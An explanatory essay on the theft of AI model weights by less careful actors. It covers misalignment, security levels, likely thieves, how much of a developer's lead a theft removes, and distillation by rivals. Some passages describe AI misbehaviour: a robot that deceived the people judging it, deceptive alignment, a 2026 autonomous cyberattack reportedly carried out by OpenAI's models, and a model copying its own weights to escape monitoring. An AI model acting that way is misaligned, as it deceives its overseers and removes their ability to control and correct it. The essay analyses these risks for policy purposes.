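# Theft of AI model weights by less careful actors when alignment is hard

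## The claim that theft by less careful actors is dangerous

Weight theft is the copying of a trained AI model's parameters without the developer's permission. One of several reasons to prevent it depends more on the model than on the thief's intentions. Suppose a developer has built a very capable model and does not yet know whether it will reliably do what people want. A careful developer might restrict access to the model and study it for a year. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without doing that study. The developer then has a competitor with an equally capable model, which makes a year of study harder to justify.

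### What a thief takes

A language model predicts what text comes next. It converts the text it is given into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and turns the result back into words. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training the developer's computers adjust them a little at a time, using an enormous amount of data, until the predictions are good. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes the weights as billions of numbers that represent the model's knowledge.

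Almost everything a developer pays for ends up in the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is much cheaper. RAND estimated at the time that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

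All this spending produces a file, or a set of files, and a copy works as well as the original. An AI company's other secrets are harder to steal whole. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the ideas behind a model are spread across source code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. A thief who copies the weights gets the model's capabilities without having to understand how the developers achieved them. The company may not notice the theft, since a skilled intruder can copy the file without altering it, as SecurityWeek observes. But the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which RAND thinks makes their removal easier to spot than that of a design detail an engineer can memorise.

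Here, "the holder" means the developer that legitimately controls the weights, or the state behind it. "The thief" means whoever obtains the weights and can use them, whether a government, a rival company, a criminal group or an employee. A holder that serves its model over the internet can monitor how customers use it, block them, or withdraw the model. A thief with a private copy faces none of these controls. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that built-in safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once a user has the weights. He was speaking of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but his point also applies to stolen weights.

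### Misalignment, and why tests may miss it

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts in the way its developer intended. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers reward behaviour that looks right to them instead of writing a model's aims into it directly, and a model can learn behaviour that only looks right. The paper gives the example of a robot that was trained to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the people judging the footage thought it had succeeded.

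Anyone can detect that robot's behaviour by walking round the table. The more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own aims behaves well during training so that people will deploy it, then pursues those aims once it is in use. Guest and colleagues wrote in December 2023 that discussion of this was still hypothetical, since the models of the day seemed incapable of such a strategy. Cruder unintended behaviour has since become hard to dismiss. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. The attack is good evidence that a model can act far outside its developer's intentions, but much weaker evidence that a model could conceal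 settled aims for months, since Hugging Face detected it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that ordinary testing may not show whether a model is safe. When developers train a model not to misbehave, they can only penalise the misbehaviour they notice. The training may therefore produce a model that has lost a dangerous aim, or one that has kept the aim and will act on it only when nobody can stop it. Both would pass the same tests, so a developer might have to examine the model's internal workings or build other models to audit it.

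Alignment difficulty is the amount of work, time and skill it takes to make a powerful model reliably do what its developers intend. Nobody has measured it for the models that matter most here, and informed guesses differ a great deal. Karnofsky thought that making a model safe when it has a real chance to do harm could take far more work, and a different kind of work, than making it safe enough to sell. But he found the situation alarming even if safety added only about ten per cent to the effort. The case for guarding weights depends heavily on how hard alignment is, because extra months help a careful holder only if there is useful safety work to do in that time.

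### Where the claim comes from

Karnofsky was writing about what he called the deployment problem, the question of what a developer should do when it is close to building an extremely powerful system that may be dangerous. If it hurries, it may cause a catastrophe itself, but if it waits, somebody less careful may build such a system first. He compared this to a race across a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners.

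Karnofsky divided developers and governments into cautious actors, who take the risk of misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. In practice, caution means being willing to delay, limit or give up the use of a model until there is good evidence that it is safe. He hoped that at any given time the cautious actors would together have enough power to stop the incautious ones from deploying misaligned systems, or at least to prevent those systems from doing catastrophic damage. He accepted that cautious actors therefore cannot simply abstain from building powerful AI, because the incautious ones would then end up with the stronger systems.

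On this view, weight theft is about the worst thing that can happen to cautious developers, because they do the expensive and dangerous part of the work and someone else gets the result. Karnofsky therefore wanted them to share some information widely, such as techniques for making models safer, and some only with selected people, such as demonstrations of how dangerous a system is. He thought they should not share weights at all, because whoever stole a model "could be much less cautious than the actor who built it". He added that preventing theft might require security well beyond what a business would normally aim for, since an ordinary company does not expect to hold off a determined state.

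The word "could" is important here. In a companion essay of the same year, Karnofsky imagined a company that expects to build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. The company spends that time making its models safe. Karnofsky explicitly assumed that it was a good actor. That is fair in a thought experiment, but anyone who applies the conclusion to an existing company needs evidence that the company is a good actor.

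Guest and colleagues reach a similar recommendation by an argument that does not assume a virtuous holder. They describe a "dangerous valley", a range of risk in which deploying a model is in the developer's interest but not in society's. This happens because a developer weighs its gain from deployment against only its own losses, while most of the losses in a catastrophe fall on other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 from deployment and loses 50 in a catastrophe. Self-interest then favours deployment whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 10/50, or 20 per cent. If society as a whole gains 100 and loses 10,000, it should want deployment only when the probability is below 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. A model whose risk lies between 1 and 20 per cent is in the valley. A little alignment work can therefore make matters worse, by lowering a model's risk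 from a level at which nobody would deploy it to one at which somebody will.

Guest and colleagues propose, among other remedies, limiting the number of actors who can push society into the valley on their own. They want strong security around the weights of the riskiest models so that reckless actors cannot steal and deploy them. They acknowledge that such policies have drawbacks, including the concentration of power.

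The emphasis on the number of actors is helpful because it shows that a theft can add danger even if the thief is as careful as the holder. Either could misjudge how risky the model is, and one mistaken deployment is enough to cause harm. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 19 per cent. The true increase would be smaller, since both are judging the same model and will tend to make the same mistakes, but it would not be zero. A reckless thief would increase the danger further.

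### The five links

Put together, the argument has five links, and each raises its own questions of fact.

| Link | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Somebody can steal the weights of a leading model. | Who could steal model weights, and what the thief would still lack |
| 2. The thief can run the model and put it to use. | The same section |
| 3. The theft shortens the holder's lead, meaning the time before the next actor reaches the same capability. | How much of a lead a theft removes |
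| 4. A holder with a shorter lead does less safety work. | Why a developer with a shorter lead may cut safety work; The argument that better security makes races worse |
| 5. The thief is less careful than the holder. | How careful the present holders of frontier models are; How careful the likely thieves would be |

The argument has two routes to harm that share only the first two links, so one broken link need not defeat both. On the direct route, which goes from the second link straight to the fifth, the thief deploys a misaligned model that the holder would have kept back. The length of the holder's lead hardly matters here. On the race route, which includes the third and fourth links, the holder sees its lead shrink and releases its next model sooner, with less checking. This route works even if the thief is very careful, provided that the holder is frightened enough. Showing that the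 holder is no more careful than the thief would therefore weaken only the direct route, while showing that developers do not speed up when rivals gain on them would weaken only the race route.

The third link also depends on replication time, which is how long the thief would have needed to build an equally capable model without stealing it. If replication would have taken three months, the theft reduced the holder's lead over that thief by at most three months, but if it would have taken five years, the theft may have removed the whole lead.

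Alignment difficulty matters to both routes because it affects how likely the stolen model is to be dangerous and how much harm a hurried holder does by skipping checks. The section *How the harm of theft depends on the difficulty of alignment* covers this. Two other sections cover why nobody can recall the copies after a theft and what developers and governments can still do.

People dispute the first link least. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some staff believed foreign governments could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. As described, their complaints concerned code and research more than weights, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in its defences.

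### Two neighbouring claims

People often make two other arguments for guarding weights alongside this one. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about attempts to steal their weights. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a click. The first warning is most naturally read as being about deliberate misuse, and the second about national advantage. Neither mentions a model that escapes the control of the people running it.

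Comparing different thieves helps separate the three claims. If a company steals a model to sell a cheap coding assistant and means no harm, someone worried only about misuse has little to fear, but someone worried about misalignment has a good deal to fear, because the company may deploy the model without finding out whether it is aligned. If the thief is instead friendly, scrupulous and as careful as the holder, most of the safety worry goes away, but the holder's shareholders still lose their investment and its government still loses an advantage.

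Success in alignment would also affect the claims in opposite ways. If researchers could make models do exactly what the people in charge of them want, accidents would become rare, and the argument about careless thieves would lose most of its force. Deliberate misuse would become easier, because a thief who retrained the model for his own purposes would have a more dependable tool. Guest and colleagues call the general difficulty the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned to. Much of the evidence for guarding weights against terrorists or rival states is therefore of little use in judging the danger from careless thieves, and a flaw in the argument about careless thieves doesn't weaken the case for guarding against misuse.

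### RAND's five security levels

All three claims need a measure of how well a holder guards its weights, and most writers on the subject use RAND's scale, which grades a system by the attackers it can probably keep out. Security level 1, or SL1, stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professional attackers who are acting opportunistically. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and SL5 most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for it. The experts RAND consulted agreed closely about the bottom of the scale but hardly at all about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder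 a top-priority state operation.

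## Who could steal model weights, and what the thief would still lack

RAND's levels rank attackers by skill and effort but leave out motive, which affects whether a thief would sell a model, publish it or use it for research. The most likely thieves are leading states, lesser states, rival companies, criminal groups and employees acting on their convictions. Some of them could probably take a leading model's weights but do little with them, while others could do a great deal with the weights but would have trouble getting them.

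### Thefts that have come to light

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts and backed by many governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This seems to contradict RAND's count of at least one irreversible leak, but the two probably count different things, since the leaks of 2023 and 2024 seem to have come from people the developers had trusted with a copy, not from break-ins.

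A lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that weights are safe, since a developer may not notice a theft, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. To get around this problem, Ro Khanna sent letters dated 30 September 2026 asking the five companies for data on attempted thefts and an account of how they protect their weights. Alper reports that only a few cases of stolen weights are known, and that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Full answers to Khanna would be useful mainly for their information about failed attempts, which outsiders seldom hear about.

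The closest case to a confirmed theft since then was in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators blamed it on a well-known criminal group seeking money. In the second, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own work on them. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites a Bloomberg report that these intruders accessed tens of thousands of files.

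Fireworks first said it had no evidence that anyone had reached its customers' models. It later found that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. "Secrets" here are the digital keys that let people and programs into a system. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* and the business magazine Inc. Russia both list model weights among the compromised data.

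None of these accounts makes clear whether the intruders copied whole, usable models. Fireworks mostly runs open-weight models, so the files were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. The case is poor evidence that criminals could reach a leading developer's best model. It does show that when a company gives its weights to a supplier, it exposes them to any weakness in the supplier's security.

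The best-documented theft from the leading developers themselves involved technical documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages on Google's chips and on the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He had founded an AI company in China while still at Google, and prosecutors said he meant to help entities controlled by the Chinese government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The reported list of what he took does not include weights.

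### How well developers guard their weights now

Outsiders mostly learn about a developer's security when it fails. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup founded a few months earlier by former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Washington Post, says the break-in took under twelve hours and gave Cathedral meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and internal messages.

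Anthropic disputes part of this. It says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to an outside supplier's product. By Anthropic's account, the agents reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of their activity before Cathedral reported it. Both companies have reasons to favor their own version, since Cathedral has investors and federal customers to impress and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Neither company mentions model weights in its account.

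Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations using a device behind a conference-room television. His lawyer said prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or of acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Nelson's *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out* reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had accessed weights, source code or customer data. It also cites a Vox report that friendly hackers, who look for weaknesses in order to expose them, got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours.

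These incidents are hard to translate into a level on RAND's scale. If a new startup can read a company's internal messages within a day, the company's office systems probably fall short of SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates. But a sensible developer protects its weights better than its salary data, and nothing in the reports suggests that these intruders tested the defences around the weights.

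People who know the industry are pessimistic about security against the most capable attackers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Vox, "If China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff." Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in a public lecture in Toronto that the field cannot adequately secure its work. If Kokotajlo is right, the developers are below SL5, and many are probably below SL4. Both men were giving informed judgements, not test results.

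David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until September 2026, gave Vox several reasons for the weakness. Competition pushes companies to move quickly, and security has sometimes had less prestige there than alignment research. He also said that the agents are now capable enough that their developers can find them hard to contain.

Such agents may also help the attackers. RAND drew up its security levels in 2024, when a small group could do roughly what its members could do themselves. If a few competent hackers can now direct many AI agents, they may manage what once took a large criminal organisation, and a defence that met SL3 two years ago may no longer stop the attackers it was built to stop. Commenting on the Cathedral affair, an unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if some youngsters with a new company could do this, the Chinese were potentially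 not far behind.

### What each thief could take and do

A leading state is the hardest thief to stop. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, meaning that no developer could count on keeping out a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Such a state can also target a developer's staff. According to Mint, OpenAI warns its employees that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them, and one training scenario features a spy who befriends an employee at a children's playground. The leading companies have hired thousands of people quickly, which makes their staff easier to target.

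A leading state would want the weights for military and intelligence work and, above all, for its own AI research. It would probably keep them to itself. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hastily written blog post, Banerjee argues that a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model because being found out would damage its diplomatic relations. A developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious public model to check whether it is a stolen copy.

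An actor that can steal a model cannot always make good use of it. Banerjee's example is Russia, which has formidable hackers but would lose money selling access to a stolen model online, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the thief offered a stolen model that nobody else was selling yet, Banerjee expects that the developer would release its own best model and undercut the thief, though perhaps only after some delay inside the company.

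Less powerful states are even less able to steal weights themselves, but they might recruit an insider or buy the weights from whoever stole them. Saudi Arabia has recruited an insider at Twitter. In 2022 a court found the former employee guilty of spying for the kingdom, and prosecutors said he had passed on private data about its critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Copying terabytes of closely guarded weights would be much harder than looking up user records, but paying an insider costs far less than training a model.

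Banerjee guesses that a state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but gives reasons to doubt it. A buyer could not earn the money back by selling access, and would learn little about how to build the next model. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best, the buyer could also wait and get something similar for free. That last reason is weaker if developers hold back their best models for long periods, or if companies stop releasing open-weight models.

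A rival AI company could put stolen weights to use fastest, since it already has chips and engineers. But it could hardly sell the model openly, and in a country with working courts it would face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. Staff who change jobs are a more common source of leaks. Mint reports that Elon Musk's xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, and that Apple and OpenAI are in litigation over employees said to have taken confidential files to new jobs.

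Rivals can also get some of what they want more easily through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale. A company that can distill a model has less reason to risk stealing its weights, at least while the developer sells access to the model.

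Criminals currently seem to find access to models more profitable than the models themselves. Fireworks connected its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's paid access to AI models, or the hardware to run them, and leave the company with the bill. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total for some victims. The researchers also describe a growing market in which groups resell stolen access.

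This suggests that criminals have little use for weights today, since they can steal access to a working service that comes with its own computers. But it also shows that a lack of hardware need not stop a criminal group for long. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, $100,000 of computing would produce at least 20 billion tokens. The comparison is rough because the victims' bills include the provider's profit and newer models may cost more to run, but a gang that diverted that much computing to a stolen model could do a lot with it.

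An employee who believes that everyone should have the most powerful models would not need computing power, only a way to get the weights out and publish them. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3, and some employees have legitimate access that an outsider would have to work for. Banerjee thinks release by activists opposed to closed models is very unlikely, and doesn't worry much about weaker attackers in general because states would be more frightening. That ranking makes sense for judging what the original thief will do, but it is less convincing when the worry is carelessness, because anyone can get a published model, including people no state would have chosen to supply.

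Banerjee adds the model itself to the list of possible thieves. A misaligned model might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors, so that it could act without its developer's constraints. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, and Alper reports that Meta and Google have seen similar behaviour. To escape with its own weights, a model would also need to find enough hardware to run on and keep it. The defences that stop a human thief from taking the weights would also help against this.

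### What is missing from the file

Stolen weights let a thief run one model, but they don't supply chips, which many thieves lack most. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes remarks to investors, leaked in July 2026, by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By his account, training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and DeepSeek could get only 16,000 of them. Huawei expected to be able to make 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies combined. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable".

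The figures come from a leak, and Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, used them to argue for export controls. The founder was explaining himself to investors and may have had reasons to blame a supplier. Still, the gap he described is so wide that errors in the figures would hardly matter.

Liang was talking about training, which a thief skips. Suppose one running copy of a stolen model takes up 64 chips (an invented number). Then 16,000 chips would run 250 copies, each of which can answer many requests at once. That is plenty for an intelligence agency or a research laboratory, but far too little for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The chip shortage therefore makes theft more attractive to a company like DeepSeek, because it can't train an equivalent model, but also limits how widely it could use a stolen one.

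The limit can also change. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, says that the Chinese company Moonshot almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it either used remotely in Thailand or had smuggled into China. A thief could try the same routes. The owner of rented computers abroad might notice the stolen weights on them, but a thief who bought smuggled chips would avoid that risk.

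The weights also contain little of the know-how that produced them. Banerjee points out that they reveal a model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, and not much else. A thief would not learn how the developer chose its data, or which training methods it tried and abandoned. If the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief might be able to get the secrets by asking the model, though a reader who commented on the post doubted that today's developers do this. Banerjee's more important caveat seems to be that anyone good enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too. The documents Ding took would have been useful to a thief of weights because they concern the machinery that large models need.

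Stolen weights also stay as they were on the day of the theft. The developer can correct the model's faults and train its successor, while the thief has to do any further work without the developer's methods. If the developer releases a better model every few months, a single theft loses much of its value within a year. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again, which Banerjee suspects would be harder because a developer that discovered the first theft would tighten its security.

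Finally, the thief would lack the developer's staff. Competent engineers elsewhere could work out what the staff know about making the model useful. But the staff also know how the model goes wrong, including which tests it has failed, when it has misbehaved, and what monitoring catches it. If even the people who built an agent find it hard to contain, as Robinson says, a thief who starts with only the weights will find it harder. A careful thief could repeat the tests, but would spend time rediscovering faults the developer had already found.

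### Why an unreleased model is worth more

Most reasons to doubt that weights are valuable apply to models already on sale. Anyone can buy access to a released model, and rivals can distil it. Stealing the weights gives a thief privacy, freedom from the developer's rules and protection from being cut off. These are worth something, but they don't put the thief ahead of anyone.

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be worth far more if it speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research just as much, which Banerjee argues would make it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. Without the theft, the gap would widen quickly, because OpenAI would do five months' worth of research every month.

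The fivefold figure assumes that the model would help the thief as much as it helped the holder, which is doubtful if the thief has fewer chips, because AI research involves experiments that take computing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research project takes the holder nine weeks of human work and one week of computing. If the model cuts the human work to one week, the project takes two weeks instead of ten, a fivefold gain. A thief with an eighth as many chips needs eight weeks for the computing, so the theft cuts its time for the same project from 17 weeks to 9. That is less than a twofold gain, and the holder is still more than four times as fast.

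An eighth may be too high an estimate for some thieves. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. But a thief with few chips would choose experiments that need less computing power, and might use the stolen model to find more efficient ways to run them, so the true gain could well be larger than this calculation suggests. Banerjee's argument still holds in a weaker form, that the theft would be worth a great deal to a state that already had large data centres and rather less to one that did not.

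If an attacker might get only one chance, as Banerjee suggests, a thief who could already reach the weights would do better to wait for a model that greatly speeds up research, and to steal it while the developer is still using it only internally. That is also when the developer has had the least time to find out whether the model is safe.

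## How much of a lead a theft removes

A thief who steals an unreleased model that speeds up AI research may still not catch up with the holder. The holder's lead consists of replication time, which is how long others would need to reproduce the model, and a compute advantage, which is the extra time the holder gains by having more computing power to build the next model. A theft removes only the replication time, because the chips stay in the holder's data centres.

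### An example with two rivals

In a scenario from an online forum debate about AI security, X, a company or country, has an AI agent that can do about 90 per cent of the work of AI research. Using all its compute, X could train a much better agent in four months, then use that agent to train a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, in another four. Its rival Y has a fifth as much compute, so each step would take Y 20 months. Without stealing the weights, Y would first need 18 months to build an agent as good as X's present one.

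Without a theft, Y spends 18 months catching up and 40 months on the two steps, so it reaches superintelligence after 58 months. X gets there after 8 months, a lead of 50 months. If Y steals the weights at the start, it skips the 18 months of catching up and finishes after 40. This reduces X's lead to 32 months, a cut of a little over a third.

The same theft does far more damage if Y has more compute:

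| Y's compute compared with X's | Months Y needs for the two steps | X's lead without a theft | X's lead after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 40 | 50 months | 32 months |
| Half | 16 | 26 months | 8 months |
| The same | 8 | 18 months | None |

Suppose X needs T months to finish and has k times as much compute as Y, and Y would need R months to replicate X's model. Y finishes after R + kT months without the weights and after kT months with them, so a theft cuts X's lead from R + (k − 1)T months to (k − 1)T. If the rivals have equal compute, k is 1 and the whole lead is replication time, so a single theft can remove all of it. If the thief is short of chips, as Chinese developers say they are, X keeps much more of its lead.

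The table assumes a replication time of 18 months in every row. That probably overstates how much of the lead a theft removes in the last two rows, because a rival with more compute would have caught up sooner without the theft.

X's extra compute may also save less time than the scenario implies. The scenario assumes that a fifth of the compute makes every step take five times as long, but more chips may not speed up some of the work, such as finding out why a training run went wrong. Suppose such work takes two of the four months in each of X's steps, and computing takes the other two. Y would then need 12 months for each step (2 for that work and 10 for computing), and X's lead after a theft would be 16 months instead of 32.

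Faster progress would also shrink the compute advantage, because the months X gains from better chips depend on how long the remaining work takes. The 18 months of replication time would stay the same, at least in this model. If each step took X two months and Y ten, X's lead would be 34 months without a theft and 16 after one, so the theft would remove more than half of it.

Y could also steal more than once. Copying a model's weights gives Y the benefit of the compute X spent training it. If Y took the improved agent after four months, it would have one 20-month step left and would finish after 24 months, 16 months after X. If it also stole the superintelligence, it would have no training left to do. X's chips therefore preserve its lead only if X secures its later models better than the first.

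### Planning for the worst case

X doesn't know the true figures. The central ones make a theft look tolerable when Y has a fifth of the compute, since 32 months is four times as long as X needs to finish, but the ranges around them are wide. In the scenario, X thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that each of its own steps will take between two and eight months. Y knows less about X's work, so its range for each of X's steps is one to 16 months. X is just as unsure about Y's work, which gives a range of 5 to 80 months for each of Y's steps with a fifth of the compute. The range for replication is 12 to 24 months.

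The forum commenter who devised the scenario used the low ends of these ranges. If Y has the weights, it might have a superintelligence in as little as 5 months. If Y has to replicate the agent first, the minimum is 17 months (12 plus 5). X expects to need 8 months, so in the bad case it would finish 9 months before Y without a theft and 3 months after Y with one.

The figures contain a mistake, because 5 months is the low end for a single step and Y has to take two. If both steps went as fast as X fears, Y would need 10 months with stolen weights and 22 months without them. X would then narrowly win after a theft if its own work went to plan. But X's steps might take 8 months each, or 16 in total. At that pace, X would still win without a theft but would lose by 6 months after one. The corrected figures therefore support the commenter's conclusion that a theft can turn a race X is almost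 sure to win into one it could lose.

A frightened X pays attention to the low end of the range because it wants to know whether Y could finish first. If X expects to finish in 8 months, it makes little difference whether Y needs 40 months or 80. An 80 per cent range typically leaves about one chance in ten that a step will go faster than the low end. In the scenario, the leaders on each side think a rival's victory would be better than extinction, though perhaps not by much. People with that view would give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of losing. The next section discusses how much safety work they would give up.

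X could easily take this reasoning too far. X is unlikely to be unusually slow while Y is unusually fast, because a step that turns out to be hard for X will probably also be hard for Y, which has fewer chips. For both to happen, Y would need a better method, or more compute than X believed it had. X would be right to worry about that possibility, but if it treated the worst case as likely, it would rush when it still had plenty of time.

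### How far behind rivals are now

The measured gaps between published models are much shorter than 18 months. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports on a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute found that Chinese open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been about six to ten months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written after DeepSeek's success, cites an expert estimate that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind.

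The institute's comparison covers cybersecurity tasks, and the gap in other work could be different. Its two estimates, whose ranges overlap, can't establish an exponential trend, so they don't justify the prediction by Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, who told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon disappear. If models now improve faster than they did in 2025, a five-month gap may represent as much progress as an eight-month gap did then.

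Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may be closer to the best models than the institute's range suggests. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only the two flagship models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot says K3 is still behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. But CBS News reports that Moonshot claims K3 did better than both flagships at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

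If replication takes four to seven months instead of 18, a theft shortens X's lead by much less. X's lead over a rival with a fifth of its compute falls from 36–39 months to 32, a loss of less than 20%. A theft still removes X's whole lead over a rival with equal compute, but that lead was only a few months long.

The example predicts that a rival with far less compute will fall further and further behind, but the measured gaps show the Chinese developers catching up despite their shortage of chips. They may have obtained more compute than outsiders know about, or found ways to do more with less. They may also be learning from the leading models as soon as those models come out. If this accounts for much of their progress, the gap is a poor guide to how long they would need to match a model they had never been able to use.

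The Cipher Brief distinguishes models that a developer is testing before release from specialised models that it uses for its own research and might never sell. A thief who steals a model before its release gains the remaining testing time as well as the time rivals would need to replicate it. If the developer keeps the model for three months and rivals match it four to seven months after release, a thief who took it on the first day would gain seven to ten months. A specialised research model that stays inside the company may take rivals much longer to replicate, because they cannot try it, measure it or train on its answers.

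The Cipher Brief also suggests that a thief could avoid some of the effects of American restrictions on chip sales by training smaller, cheaper models on a stolen model's outputs. A thief with few chips could then serve more users or run more research agents. Training a model better than the stolen one would still take a lot of compute, so this would reduce the original holder's compute advantage but not remove it.

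### Losing a lead without a theft

A rival can use distillation to reduce a lead without stealing the weights. It sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to give similar answers. If the stronger model also reveals its reasoning, the rival can train on that too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic complains that competitors can use the same method to acquire its capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently.

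In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's figures as over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and just over 150,000 for DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If so, a lead that depends on a released model starts to shrink almost at once.

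In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of a still larger campaign, according to a Reuters account carried in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that people linked to Alibaba had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer might reach in a working day, so Anthropic would have had difficulty spotting these accounts by volume alone.

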